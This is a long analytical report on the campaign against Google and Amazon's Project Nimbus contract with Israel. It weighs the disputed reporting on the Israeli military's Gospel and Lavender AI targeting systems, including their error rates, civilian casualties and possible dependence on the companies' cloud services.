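# The Lavender and Gospel reports and the No Tech for Apartheid campaign against Project Nimbus

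## Project Nimbus, the worker campaign and its use of the reports

Project Nimbus is a 2021 contract, worth about $1.2 billion, under which Google and Amazon supply cloud computing and artificial intelligence (AI) services to the Israeli state. In October 2021, advocacy groups launched No Tech for Apartheid, a campaign to end the contract, in support of workers at the two companies. The campaign's first arguments concerned surveillance, land and military occupation. It could make another after two news outlets reported, in November 2023 and April 2024, that the Israeli military was using AI systems to produce bombing targets in Gaza. One system, Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), reportedly proposes buildings and other structures as targets. Another, Lavender, reportedly rates people by how likely they are to be militants. The reports relied heavily on anonymous sources, and the Israeli military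 disputes important parts of them.

The outlets were +972 Magazine, which *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) describes as an Israeli-Palestinian publication, and the Hebrew-language Local Call. Their first report came out weeks into the war that followed the Hamas-led attack on Israel of 7 October 2023. According to Breese, that attack killed about 1,200 people, and Israeli military officials have since put the number killed in Gaza at 70,000. In October 2025 the two outlets also published leaked documents about the Nimbus contract, so they are a main source on both the targeting systems and the companies' dealings with Israel.

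### What Google and Amazon sold

In a public cloud, customers rent storage and processing power in the data centres of a company such as Google or Amazon and use them over a network, instead of buying their own servers. "Public" means that the service is on general sale, not that outsiders can read the data. The companies also sell ready-made software that runs in the cloud. Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS, 2021), listed databases, analytics and machine learning among the services it would offer from new data centres in Israel.

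Most of this is general-purpose, so an outsider can learn little about its use from a description of the product. A hospital can train a model on patient scans with the same kind of tool that an intelligence unit might use on photographs of faces. *Google Workers Revolt Over $1.2 Billion Contract With Israel* (Perrigo, 2024), a TIME article, gives the example of AutoML, a Google product that customers can use to quickly train a machine-learning model on their own data. Three Google workers told Perrigo that Israel could in theory build a surveillance or targeting tool with it. Perrigo found no evidence that Israel had done so, and Google did not answer when asked whether Nimbus included AutoML.

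Project Nimbus began at the start of 2019, according to *Nimbus Tender*, a notice from the Government Procurement Administration, the Finance Ministry body that leads the project. The notice lists the Ministry of Defense and the Israeli military among the partners. In April 2021 Google and AWS won the tender for the cloud platform over Microsoft, Oracle and IBM. Solomon's *Google, AWS win $1.2 billion Israel tender for cloud services* reports that the price was 4 billion shekels and that all the data were to stay inside Israel under strict security rules. Separate tenders covered the government's strategy for moving to the cloud, the move itself, and later fine-tuning.

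Israel announced the signing on 24 May 2021. The Reuters report *Israel signs cloud services deal with Amazon, Google* (Scheer, 2021) quoted the Finance Ministry as saying that Nimbus would serve "the government, the defence system and other groups in the economy". Google's announcement, *Google Cloud selected to provide cloud services* (Daniels, 2021), emphasised healthcare, transport and education, but also extended the agreement to "all government entities from across the state". Amazon listed ministries, municipalities and government-owned companies, and did not mention the military.

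The Israeli government has itself said that the contract covers the military. Google told Perrigo that Nimbus was for ordinary ministries on its commercial platform and that its work was not aimed at "highly sensitive or classified military workloads" relevant to weapons or intelligence. Google's account and the Finance Ministry's statement can both be true, since an army also has payrolls and warehouses to run. Scheer also reported that some government data would stay off the cloud altogether. None of this rules out a more directly military use, and Google and Amazon have not published a list of what the military buys.

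### The campaign's case in 2021

The Nimbus contract was signed in the same month as an Israeli assault on Gaza that killed more than 250 people, and the workers who objected to the contract connected the two from the start. On 12 October 2021, a group of them published an open letter in The Guardian, remaining anonymous because they feared retaliation. They wrote that Nimbus "allows for further surveillance of and unlawful data collection on Palestinians" and helps Israel expand illegal settlements (quoted in Common Dreams, 2021).

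No Tech for Apartheid followed a day later. More than 40 organisations backed it, including Jewish Voice for Peace, MPower Change and Fight for the Future, according to the launch announcement, Fight for the Future's *40+ Organizations Join 500+ Tech Workers* (2021). They demanded that both companies cancel the contract and cut their ties with the Israeli military. They had some reason to think that pressure might work, because Google's workers had pushed the company into dropping a Pentagon contract in 2018.

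The campaign's argument about land centred on one customer, the Israel Land Authority. The campaign holds that this state agency allots land in ways that expand Jewish settlements and hem in Palestinian towns, and that Google and Amazon help it to do so if they host its data. Rethinking Foreign Policy (2021) quotes an article in which the organisers Gabriel Schubiner of Google and Bathool Syed of Amazon made this argument. They also wrote that the cloud services would help the Israeli military to demolish Palestinian homes and to carry out attacks on Gaza, where its attacks had hit hospitals. The campaign was therefore citing military violence two years before +972 and Local Call published their investigation of Gospel.

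Some of the campaign's speakers were more careful than others about what they knew. Stefanie Fox of Jewish Voice for Peace said that the services "can be used" for surveillance and for taking land, which is a claim about possible use. In the same announcement, Evan Greer of Fight for the Future went much further and said that the companies' technology "powers drones, surveillance, and sophisticated weaponry for the Israeli military". Greer gave no evidence. The contract had been signed less than five months earlier, and Amazon's Israeli data centres were not due to open until 2023. No Tech For Apartheid wrote on its own web page that the two companies were helping to make Israeli rule "even deadlier for Palestinians", without naming a weapon or a system.

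The workers' letter already uses the word "targeting", but in the passage republished by Common Dreams it refers to the targeting of the companies' own users, not to software that picks out buildings to bomb. The workers wrote that contracts with "militarized organizations in the U.S. and beyond" led to the surveillance and targeting of those users.

Critics questioned whether this was a workers' movement. The Washington Free Beacon (2021), a conservative American outlet, described a campaign led by longtime anti-Israel activists and relayed accusations of "astroturf", an organised effort made to look spontaneous. It noted that the letter claimed just over 90 signers at Google and 300 at Amazon; a day later the campaign claimed more than 500. The organisations did do much of the work, but they had put their names on the launch announcement, and Schubiner and Syed had made the workers' case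 under their own names. Ariel Koren, who also opposed Nimbus, resigned from Google in 2022, saying that the company had tried to retaliate against her for it. Axios' *Group of Google workers wants an end to contract with Israeli government* (2022) reported that her stated worry was still surveillance.

### After the Gospel and Lavender reports

Perrigo's article of 8 April 2024 gives the best account of the campaign's reasoning as the reports were spreading. About 40 Google employees were then closely involved in organising. They based their protest on the Finance Ministry's statement that the defence ministry would use Nimbus, the kinds of tools that Google's cloud probably offered, and Google's apparent inability to see what Israel did with them. They did not base it on the reports on AI targeting, though they worried that Israel could use Google's tools for "military targeting".

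It was Perrigo who introduced the reports. He added that, as of April 2024, nobody knew which cloud provider, if any, supplied the computing power behind such a system, and there was no evidence that Google's or Amazon's technology had been used to kill civilians.

The news about military AI most clearly affected the argument of Schubiner, who had by then left Google. In 2021 he objected to home demolitions, settlements and air strikes. In 2024 he told Perrigo that Google was selling powerful technology to an institution that had "demonstrated the desire to abuse and weaponize AI for all parts of war". He named neither Gospel nor Lavender, and he did not claim that either ran on Google's servers. He argued that Google should expect a military that already uses AI in this way to misuse what it buys. Rachel Westrick, a Google software engineer, based her argument on the lack of oversight of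 the technology, saying that without oversight the Israeli military "will use it for violent means". Both predicted how the military would use what Google sells it, and both predictions could be reasonable even if Lavender has never run on a commercial cloud.

Vidana Abdel Khalek, who worked on trust and safety policy at Google, accused the company more directly in a resignation email of 25 March 2024, before the Lavender report was published. She listed the deaths of more than 13,000 children and attacks on people seeking aid, and told Google's leaders that by providing cloud AI they were "contributing to these horrors". She did not claim that Google supplied a targeting system.

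None of the workers Perrigo quoted named Gospel or Lavender. Hasan Ibraheem did not name them either in the clip that KQED broadcast after protesters blocked the entrance to Google's developer conference. He said that workers did not want their labour to go "towards aiding a genocide". The campaign's web page does not mention either system, but its text dates from 2021, before the +972 and Local Call reports. These sources are too few to show how often the campaign named the systems during the war.

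In late September 2024, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group and an ally of the campaign, wrote to Amazon and Google, asking them to explain by 1 November how they were keeping their public promises on human rights. After neither company answered, it published the letters and called Nimbus "a human rights crisis in the making as evidenced by" programs like Lavender and Where's Daddy? (a system that reportedly alerts the military when a marked person enters the family home).

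EFF mentioned both programs alongside the contract without saying that Nimbus runs either one, and a few lines later it placed the companies' technologies "at the heart of this surveillance scheme". A reader could easily conclude that Lavender is a Google or Amazon product, which EFF had neither said nor shown. EFF's demands were more modest. It wanted the companies to disclose what they do under Nimbus, produce their risk assessments and explain how they respond to reports of misuse. Suspicion is a fair basis for these requests, and it persists partly because the companies have not answered them.

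Other writers left out this caution. A 2025 comment piece in The Nation on organising technology workers referred to "Palestinians bombed by the AI platforms of Google and Amazon". This unqualified claim that the companies' AI takes part in the bombing needs a kind of evidence that Schubiner's argument does not.

### The sit-ins and what followed

On 16 April 2024, dozens of Google employees occupied company offices in New York and in Sunnyvale, California, and said they would stay until executives pulled out of Nimbus. Google dismissed 28 employees that week, nine of whom had been arrested over the sit-in, according to Fortune (2024). Two days after the protest, chief executive Sundar Pichai warned staff not to use the company "as a personal platform", according to a second Fortune article (2024). The Lavender report had appeared that month, but Common Dreams' *Workers Stage Sit-Ins to Demand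 Google End Israeli Cloud Contract* (2024) instead cites as background reports that Google might soon expand its work with the Israeli government. The dispute had also been escalating before Lavender became public. In March, Google had dismissed Eddie Hatfield, a cloud engineer, for interrupting a speech by its managing director for Israel. Zelda Montes, one of the workers dismissed in April, had first heard of Nimbus about six months earlier, according to Kerr (2024), in *Google worker says the company is ‘silencing our voices’*. Some of the protesters may well have read about Lavender, but the timing alone does not show that it motivated them.

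By late 2026, protest at Google had widened from Nimbus to the company's military work in general. Biddle (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, resigned in October over the contracts with Israel and the Pentagon. She spoke out despite a lifetime ban on disparaging the company. Breese reports that in early November a Google executive told UK staff the company would not enforce that ban against former employees. By 20 November, 248 Amazon workers had signed a petition against selling facial recognition to Israel, according to Saunders (2026) in *Amazon Worker Intifada calls on company to investigate and cease facial recognition*.

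### The argument

The case that joins the +972 and Local Call reports to Nimbus is narrower than the campaign's whole case. Someone who thinks that Google and Amazon should not store data for the Israel Land Authority can demand an end to the contract without an opinion on Lavender. The newer argument does depend on a link between the companies and the targeting, and "support" can mean several things here. Google or Amazon might run a targeting system on their servers, hold intelligence that feeds one, or merely provide computing that frees the military's own machines for the job. The less direct the link, the easier it is to establish and the less blame it carries. Set out in full, the argument is this:

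1. The Israeli military used AI to choose targets with little human review, and many civilians died.
2. Google and Amazon services under Nimbus support that work.
3. A company that knowingly supplies such support shares responsibility for the result and should withdraw.

Therefore the contract should end.

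## What Gospel and Lavender are reported to do, and what Israel denies

The claim that the Israeli military let AI choose targets with little human review depends mostly on anonymous intelligence officers who spoke to +972 and Local Call. A smaller body of evidence, none of it produced for this dispute, comes from interviews, a lecture and a book in which senior Israeli officers described their targeting technology.

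### Gospel and the supply of targets

+972 Magazine published the first investigation, *‘A mass assassination factory’*, on 30 November 2023. Yuval Abraham, an Israeli journalist, based it on conversations with seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence community, some of whom drew on experience from earlier wars. They said that Gospel processes more data than tens of thousands of intelligence officers could, and that the structures it recommends bombing include the homes of suspected members of Hamas and of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, another armed group.

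Nobody disputes that Gospel exists. On 2 November 2023 the military announced that it used "automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace", and a senior intelligence official credited it with precise strikes and minimal harm to non-combatants. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, told the news site Ynet that an AI-based machine had produced 100 new targets a day during the war of May 2021, whereas the military had at times in the past produced 50 a year in Gaza.

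The military said that it attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the 2023 war, or about 430 a day. It attacked about 136 a day in the 2021 war and at most 122 a day in 2014. Former officers told +972 Magazine that in both earlier wars the air force ran out of targets of military value within weeks. Gospel may explain why this did not happen in 2023, but the military had also widened its definition of a target, which would lengthen the target list even without AI. By the military's own count, half of the 2,687 targets it bombed in the first five days were "power targets", meaning high-rises and public buildings. The officers said that it hit these to shock civilians into putting pressure on Hamas.

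A former officer said that a person looks at each target before an attack but "need not spend a lot of time" on it. A source from the military's targeting division said that staff worked from a checklist and that their superiors judged them by the number of targets they produced. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (December 2023) reported the military's position that Gospel helped it find enemy fighters and equipment quickly while reducing civilian casualties.

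### Lavender, step by step

Lavender marks people instead of structures. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024) drew on six intelligence officers who served in the war and worked with AI targeting. They said that in earlier wars the military bombed people in their homes only if they were senior commanders, and an officer had to build the case against each one by hand. After 7 October, the military extended these home bombings to every member of Hamas's military wing, whatever their rank. Israel had not routinely tracked the junior members, so it needed a quick way to find them.

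The military trained Lavender on data about known members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad. The software learns from these examples which characteristics militants tend to share, then looks for them in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. The officers did not list these characteristics, but Yossi Sariel, the commander of Israel's signals intelligence unit, Unit 8200, gave examples in a 2021 book about a very similar machine. They include being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, as well as changing phones every few months and changing address often, both of which many civilians do in a war.

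Almost everyone in Gaza then gets a rating from 1 to 100. Officers set a threshold, and anyone who scores above it becomes a potential target. A senior officer, whom Abraham calls B., said that on a day without enough targets "we attacked at a lower threshold" because superiors were shouting for more. B. said the system marked 37,000 people at its peak.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected this description in a statement to The Guardian in April 2024. It said it does not use an AI system that identifies militants or "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". It said the system the journalists described was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives whom the military may attack. It also told +972 and Local Call that there was no kill list.

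At first Lavender was only an aid. About two weeks into the war, the officers said, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred of its selections by hand and found that it had correctly identified a link to Hamas in 90% of cases. The military then approved its sweeping use. From then on, officers did not have to look at the underlying intelligence or ask why Lavender had marked someone. For a junior suspect, they checked only that the target was a man, since the armed groups have no women in their ranks, and B. could do this by listening to a voice. He spent about 20 seconds on each target, checked dozens a day, and said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

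At 20 seconds each, one person could get through all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. At half an hour each, the list would take 18,500 hours, or about 15 twelve-hour days for a team of 100. The longer checks would have been slow and expensive, but a large intelligence service could have done them. One officer defended the short checks by saying he would not spend that much time on a junior militant. The IDF maintains that its directives require analysts to examine every target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law.

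Once Where's Daddy? or a similar tracking program sent an alert that a marked person was home, the military bombed the house. The officers said the military preferred homes because people are easier to find there. One said that when the pace of strikes dropped, he added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative. Several times, the target was not in the house when the bomb hit.

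Officers also described a fixed allowance for civilian deaths. One put it at up to 20 for each junior militant in the first weeks, another at up to 15. B. said that it fell to five after the first week and later rose again. The military on several occasions approved killing more than 100 civilians to strike a senior commander. The IDF said that its procedures require an individual assessment of each target, that it does not make these assessments by category, and that it does not strike when the expected harm is excessive.

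The officers disagree about how long this lasted. One, E., said the mass bombing of junior suspects lasted only a week or two and stopped mainly to save munitions. But the military reportedly approved Lavender's wide use about two weeks into the war, and another source said tens of thousands of names went into the tracking systems some weeks later. If E. has the dates right, the approved use of Lavender hardly overlapped with the mass strikes. The figure of 37,000 counts people marked and does not show how many of them the military attacked.

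### What 90% accuracy means

If 10% of 37,000 people were wrongly marked, that is 3,700 people. But the 10% figure came from a small sample. Assuming a sample of 300 names for illustration, the standard error is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 300), or about 1.7 percentage points. The 95% range for the true error rate is then 6.6% to 13.4%, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people.

This range accounts only for sampling error. A bigger problem is that an error rate measured at one threshold need not hold at a lower one. People with lower ratings resemble known militants less closely, so each reduction in the threshold should add a group with a larger share of errors. In a hypothetical example, 25,000 people score above the original threshold, and 10% of them are wrongly marked. The military then lowers the threshold, which adds 12,000 people, 25% of them wrongly marked. The list now has 5,500 errors, or about 15%,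 even though the original check was sound. B. said that when officers defined a Hamas operative more broadly, Lavender flagged civil defence workers and police.

A rough comparison gives some reason to doubt that Lavender's error rate was as low as 10% when its list was longest. +972 Magazine gives an Israeli estimate of about 30,000 Hamas members in Gaza. Even if Lavender had found every one of them, a list of 37,000 would contain about 7,000 other people, or about 19%. Some of those would be members of Islamic Jihad, whom the estimate leaves out, and the estimate is imprecise.

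A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said that the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry in the training data. Software trained on such examples will treat a civil servant's pattern of calls as a sign of militancy and mark other civilians with the same pattern. If the staff who reviewed the sample also counted civil defence workers as correct matches, the 90% figure measures how often Lavender's results fit their definition, not the share of people whom the military could lawfully attack.

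Phones that changed hands added errors that the sample may have missed. According to B., most mistakes happened when a target had given his phone to his son, his older brother or another man. Even if Lavender was right about the target, the bomb could fall on someone else's family. The 20-second check would catch the error if the target's wife had the phone, but not if his son did.

Misidentification would account for only a small part of the civilian deaths that the officers described. One of them, A., gave the example of a house with one militant and ten civilians. If the military bombs 100 such houses and everyone inside dies, 1,100 people are dead. With perfect identification, 1,000 of them are civilians, and with a 10% error rate, 1,010 are. Most of these deaths result from a decision, made by people, to bomb family homes and accept ten civilian deaths in each. Lavender reportedly supplied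 names fast enough for the military to apply that policy to thousands of junior suspects. Abraham cites United Nations figures showing that more than half of those killed in the first month, 6,120 people, belonged to 1,340 families, which is consistent with many strikes on homes but does not show how the military chose the homes.

### Where the accounts can be reconciled

The two sides may be describing different things. Elliott (2024), a war crimes researcher, argued in *Expedient or Reckless* that the military correctly describes what its tools were designed for and how its procedures should work, while the officers describe what happened in the first weeks of the war. Elliott noted that the military had not explicitly denied the 20-second check. Its statement to The Guardian describes what directives require of analysts, and officers under pressure can skip a required check.

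Elliott's attempt to show this from the pace of the bombing is weaker. The air force reported 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour, and he guessed that about ten military lawyers were on duty to review them. Each lawyer would have had nearly 17 minutes per target, which is hurried but much longer than 20 seconds. Those 100 hours also came before the reported approval of Lavender. A former military lawyer named Cox objected in a comment on the article that armies do not need a lawyer to review every target, and that Elliott had treated unnamed sources as accurate.

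A 2024 assessment by the advocacy group Human Rights Watch supports part of the officers' account with evidence from another source. In a February 2023 lecture, the head of data science and AI at Unit 8200 described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists", which the military first used in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch believes that this was Lavender or a tool built on the same technology. Abraham, who obtained footage of the lecture, quotes the officer as saying "We rank the results and determine the threshold". This seems hard to reconcile with the military's denial that it uses AI to predict whether someone is a terrorist. The officer added that people make the final decisions, and the military calls its systems "merely tools for analysts", but a tool that only advises analysts can still make predictions.

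The lecture also identified the method as positive-unlabelled learning. The software learns from some confirmed examples, in this case suspected militants, and a much larger group of people whose status nobody has confirmed. It has no confirmed civilians to learn from. Human Rights Watch concluded that the process relies largely on "unsubstantiated guesswork". That seems too strong, because staff can check the results by hand, as they reportedly did with the sample of several hundred. But the check has to be a good one, because the training data cannot show how often the software mistakes a civilian for a militant.

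Human Rights Watch also confirmed that the military was using a tool that does what Where's Daddy? reportedly does, but it could not confirm other technical details. It could not document when or where the military used any of these tools, or what other intelligence the military combined with them. It does not class them as autonomous weapons, because a person decides separately whether to attack. The laws of war require attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians and to take all feasible precautions, so Human Rights Watch concludes that Israeli forces broke the law if they acted on the tools' output without enough scrutiny and harmed civilians as a result.

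The dispute over permitted deaths is harder to settle by separating rules from practice, because both sides make claims about the rules themselves. A. said that the military's own international law department had given "sweeping approval" for the high numbers, while the military says that it had no such rule. One of them must be wrong, and outsiders would need the October 2023 orders to know which. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, likewise says that nobody outside can fully judge the reports without full access to the systems. In its view, the evidence suggests the military used AI more for speed than for accuracy.

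### NAZA and the military's reply

The dispute resumed in September 2026 with *NAZA*, a documentary by Abraham and Rachel Szor. The title is the military's shorthand for collateral damage. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *Collateral Damage*, officers also use it for the number of civilian deaths the military will accept in a strike. The film consists almost entirely of interviews with 24 anonymous members of Israeli military and intelligence units, recorded between 2023 and 2025.

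The film has twenty-four witnesses rather than six, but it is not an independent check on the earlier reports. The same journalist conducted the interviews, some of the witnesses may be the same, and Robert Daniels (2026), in *NAZA review*, describes the film as based on what +972, Local Call and The Guardian had already published. *NAZA*, the review in Sight and Sound, describes interviewees explaining how the military selects, hacks and tracks its targets, and why it prefers to strike them at home. They mention approvals of "20 NAZA", which matches the higher of the two figures from 2024, and in one case "1,500 NAZA", which is far higher than any figure in the Lavender report.

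The film added to what is known about Lavender mainly by prompting the military's answer on 1 October. In 2024 the military had referred only to "the 'system' your questions refer to", but this time it used the name. Ben Kimon (2026), in *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film*, quotes it as saying that Lavender is "a database that assists intelligence analysts" and not a database of approved targets. So the military accepts that Lavender exists and that analysts use it, but disputes what its output means. It added that AI "has never independently selected targets", which would be true even if an officer spent only 20 seconds on each one. It also denied that its directives had ever authorised a fixed number of civilian deaths, and said that it had never approved a strike expected to kill 500 civilians or close to that number.

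i24NEWS's *The tragic consequences of war do not justify distorting the facts* (2026) reports the military's more specific criticisms of the evidence. The military said the witnesses were junior and knew only the early, intelligence stages of a much longer process. For example, a witness might remember a first estimate of the civilians near a target but never learn what precautions planners took later. The military also said the film cited no directives or records, and gave no targets, dates, places or casualty figures for the strikes it described. According to the military, the filmmakers had not put their allegations to it beforehand and would not give it a copy of the film, so it based its reply partly on the account of a representative who had attended a screening.

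The point about early stages is fair, and B.'s account leaves room for it because he said that permission to bomb was still "subject to an examination of collateral damage". It is less convincing against the 2024 report. A. and B. had both served in a target operation room, and another source said that he had personally authorised the bombing of hundreds of homes. The report also names particular strikes, including one on 17 October 2023 in which, according to one source, the military approved the killing of about 300 civilians to kill Ayman Nofal, a Hamas brigade commander. The military could check that claim against its own files.

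Defenders of the military also argue that AI helps it estimate and reduce civilian harm, as in an interview in The Jerusalem Post's *Israel’s AI in Gaza, unpacking the claims of NAZA documentary*. Any such reduction depends on accurate estimates, and Abraham reported that automated software had miscounted the civilians in targeted homes.

The witnesses are unlikely to come forward under their own names. According to Columbia Journalism Review, the chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, said the military would examine legal action against "those involved" in the film, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu proposed revoking the citizenship of anyone who defames Israeli soldiers. In response, dozens of Israeli journalists signed a petition saying that journalists and their sources should not have to fear investigations or violence (The Seventh Eye, 2026, *Special Report*).

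## Whether the targeting systems depend on Google and Amazon

Nobody has publicly shown that Google or Amazon built Lavender or Gospel, or that either system runs on their servers. There is good evidence that the Israeli military kept intelligence on Amazon's servers and consulted some of it before air strikes, and better evidence that it rented computing power from both companies during the war. Whether Nimbus "supports" AI targeting therefore depends on which of four claims the word stands for:

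1. A company helped to build a targeting system. Proof would take a contract, some code or the testimony of someone who worked on it.
2. A company's cloud hosts the system. Technical records or bills would show this, as would testimony from the people who ran it.
3. A company's cloud holds data that the military uses in strikes. An officer who looked up the data before a strike could testify to that.
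4. A company's services extend the military's computing in general, or free its own machines for other work. Purchase records would be enough, or a statement from the officers in charge of computing.

Each claim also needs evidence that the military bought the service through Nimbus, because it has other ways of buying from cloud companies.

### The overloaded military cloud

Most of what is known comes from an investigation that +972 Magazine and Local Call published in August 2024, which Responsible Statecraft reposted as *IDF using Amazon cloud to store intel on 'everyone' in Gaza*. The reporters obtained a recording of a lecture that Colonel Racheli Dembinsky gave on 10 July 2024 at the "IT for IDF" conference near Tel Aviv. Dembinsky commanded Mamram, the unit that processes data for the whole military, so she was describing her own work. Her audience was about 100 people from the military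 and industry. The logos of AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure appeared twice in her slides.

She first described the military's internal cloud, which she called a "weapons platform". It includes applications for marking bombing targets, live footage from drones over Gaza, and systems for command and fire control. When the ground invasion began in late October 2023, the military gave so many more soldiers and staff access that the system became overloaded. Mamram switched on every spare server in the military's warehouses and set up another data centre. That was not enough, so it decided to "go outside, to the civilian world".

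A security source told the reporters much the same about an intelligence system that had served as the basis for many attacks: "There were 30 times more users, so it just crashed." The military considered moving this system to public cloud servers, but the source did not say that it did. Renting servers would have been quick. The source estimated that a million dollars gets a customer a thousand more. Anatoly Kushnir, a co-founder of Comm-IT, an Israeli firm that helps military units move to the cloud, said the military used to wait months or years to build a new service for itself.

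Dembinsky valued the companies' AI even more than their storage and said that working with them had brought "very significant operational effectiveness" in Gaza, but she did not say which services the military had bought or how they had helped. Her lecture is strong evidence that the companies extended the military's computing power, but it provides little information about targeting. It is reasonable to infer from her account that any work the military moved to the public cloud left more room on its own servers for the applications that mark targets. She did not draw that inference, and there are no public figures on how much room the military gained.

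There is fairly good evidence linking the wartime purchases from Google and Amazon to Nimbus. Security sources told the reporters that most of these purchases went through the Nimbus contract. *Upstream Harms* (2026), an article on the international law blog Opinio Juris, reports that Israel's cyber chief, Gaby Portnoy, publicly credited Nimbus with battlefield successes. His statement does not identify a system or a strike, but it suggests that the contract was useful to the military for more than office work.

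### Intelligence on Amazon's servers

Three security sources said that Israel's Military Intelligence Directorate keeps one of its data systems on AWS. The military had used the system for mass surveillance in Gaza since at least the end of 2022, and the sources said it holds information on almost everyone there. The military needed the storage partly for billions of audio files, which are much larger than text. One officer, who worked with one screen connected to the military's private systems and another connected to AWS, described making "orders from Amazon" for information.

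Storage on this scale matters because intelligence officers do not know in advance whom they will be looking for. The military used to make room for new material by deleting what seemed useless, so an officer who became interested in someone new might find nothing about him. Avi Dadon, who ran the Defense Ministry's purchasing until 2023, said on the record that to find a person to "eliminate", the military has to collect billions of seemingly uninteresting details and be able to combine them within minutes, and that its own servers cannot hold them all. He was explaining what a public cloud makes possible and was not describing a particular strike.

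Testimony about actual strikes comes from three sources who took part in the attacks. They said the AWS system had provided "supplementary information" before a number of air strikes on suspected militants, and that some of these strikes killed many civilians. Defence sources, however, called the AWS material "negligible" in operational use compared with what the military keeps on its internal systems, where most of its intelligence on militants remains. Both accounts could be true if officers consulted AWS before, say, one strike in a hundred, because the material would be negligible to the bombing campaign as a whole but could still have mattered a great deal to the people those strikes hit. The actual proportion is unknown, though the investigation describes such cases as rare.

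In one case, AWS data informed a decision not to bomb. The military had located a senior member of Hamas's military wing in a large building with hundreds of refugees and sick people inside. An intelligence source said he used AWS to gather information on who was there. The military called off the strike because it could not tell exactly where in the building the man was and feared further damage to Israel's image.

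A defender of the contract could fairly say that better information about who is inside a building can save lives, and that without it a military might bomb with less idea of who is there. But the source did not say that the AWS data had changed anyone's mind, and the same system was also used before strikes that went ahead. The case still weakens the assumption that all use of the cloud in targeting adds to the deaths. To show that AWS made the bombing deadlier, the campaign would need to know how often AWS data led officers to approve a strike and how often it led them to cancel one.

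The reporters could not confirm that the military bought this storage through Nimbus, since it can also use Defense Ministry tenders or older contracts. One source said that Microsoft was supposed to store the surveillance data until Amazon offered a better price, but that deal could have been made under Nimbus or separately. The dates are also inconclusive, because the system was in use by the end of 2022 and the investigation dates Amazon's Israeli data centres to 2023. Either the data were abroad at first or one of the dates is imprecise.

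Nimbus may have helped even if the military used another contract. Google and Amazon set up their Israeli data centres under the terms of the Nimbus tender, and Kushnir said these made it easier for "security entities, even the more sensitive ones" to store information without fear of foreign courts. The military later planned to move a collection of intercepted Palestinian calls from Microsoft's cloud to AWS, according to intelligence sources in a Guardian report excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

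None of this testimony about strikes concerns Google's servers. According to the trade publication Data Center Dynamics, the August 2024 investigation showed that the military mainly used Amazon to store surveillance data and got AI tools from Google and Microsoft. The argument that a company's cloud held data used in strikes therefore applies to Amazon.

### Where Lavender and Gospel run, and who built them

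The military told the reporters that it had not moved classified information and attack systems from its internal cloud to the public clouds. Kushnir similarly said, "The operational side is definitely not there," but added that some intelligence was. He sells cloud migration, so he has little commercial reason to understate what the military does in the cloud, though he may have wanted to protect his clients.

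Dembinsky, too, said the applications for marking targets were on the internal cloud. One of them, MapIt, lets soldiers mark targets on a shared map in real time. A security source said of it, "it looks like every house has a target". A related program called Hunter uses AI to detect patterns of behaviour. Dembinsky's and Kushnir's testimony suggests that Lavender and Gospel also run on the military's own servers, but neither of them mentioned those systems in the remarks that the reporters quoted.

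A system on the military's own servers could still contain a company's software. Colonel Assaf Navot, a former senior military computing official who now works at Comm-IT, said the challenge is to bring the "brain" of the civilian cloud, such as its AI services, into closed military networks. Microsoft sells AI tools that work without an internet connection. In 2022 an AI expert who then worked with Microsoft's cloud showed graduates of Mamram how its face recognition could spot the Hamas leader Ismail Haniyeh in a news video. Google or Amazon software could enter a targeting system in the same way without making the military's statement false, but there is no evidence that it has.

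The reporters could not confirm whether civilian companies had helped develop Lavender. *How Silicon Valley became central to Israel's war on Palestinians* (2026), an Al Jazeera article republished by the Dominican Republic Post, reports that Palantir, an American data company outside Nimbus, has denied developing Lavender or Gospel. The Washington Post found that Google Cloud employees had worked directly with the Israeli military to deliver AI tools, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. This work is closer to development than renting out servers is, but the Centre's summary does not connect the tools to a targeting system. The summary also mentions employees of Google, Meta and Microsoft who helped Unit 8200 develop a language model like ChatGPT while on military reserve duty. Because they were on reserve duty, their work is not evidence that their employers contributed.

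The dates are the best evidence that Israel did not need Nimbus to create these systems. According to the Unit 8200 lecture that Human Rights Watch examined, the military was already using a tool like Lavender in Gaza in 2021. MintPress News, a partisan American website, also lists Gospel among the programs used in the eleven-day war of May 2021, which fits the former chief of staff's account of that war. The war ended on 21 May, and Israel announced the signing of Nimbus three days later. Google's Israeli data centres opened in 2022 and Amazon's in 2023.

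A system that existed in 2021 could have come to rely on a public cloud later, as the war went on and the military tracked far more people. For Lavender, though, the timing in 2023 makes this less likely. The military reportedly approved its wide use around 21 October, about two weeks into the war. The overload that Dembinsky described came with the ground invasion at the end of the month, and Mamram tried its own spare servers first. If the mass bombing of junior suspects lasted only a week or two, as the officer E. said, it may have been nearly over when the extra cloud capacity became available. Some overlap is possible, because the investigation found that cloud companies had been serving units that handle classified information since at least October 2023.

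According to the August 2024 investigation, the military came to see Lavender as insufficiently "reliable" and used it less over time, in favour of other software. If rented computing power helped the military choose targets, it may have done more for those later programs than for Lavender.

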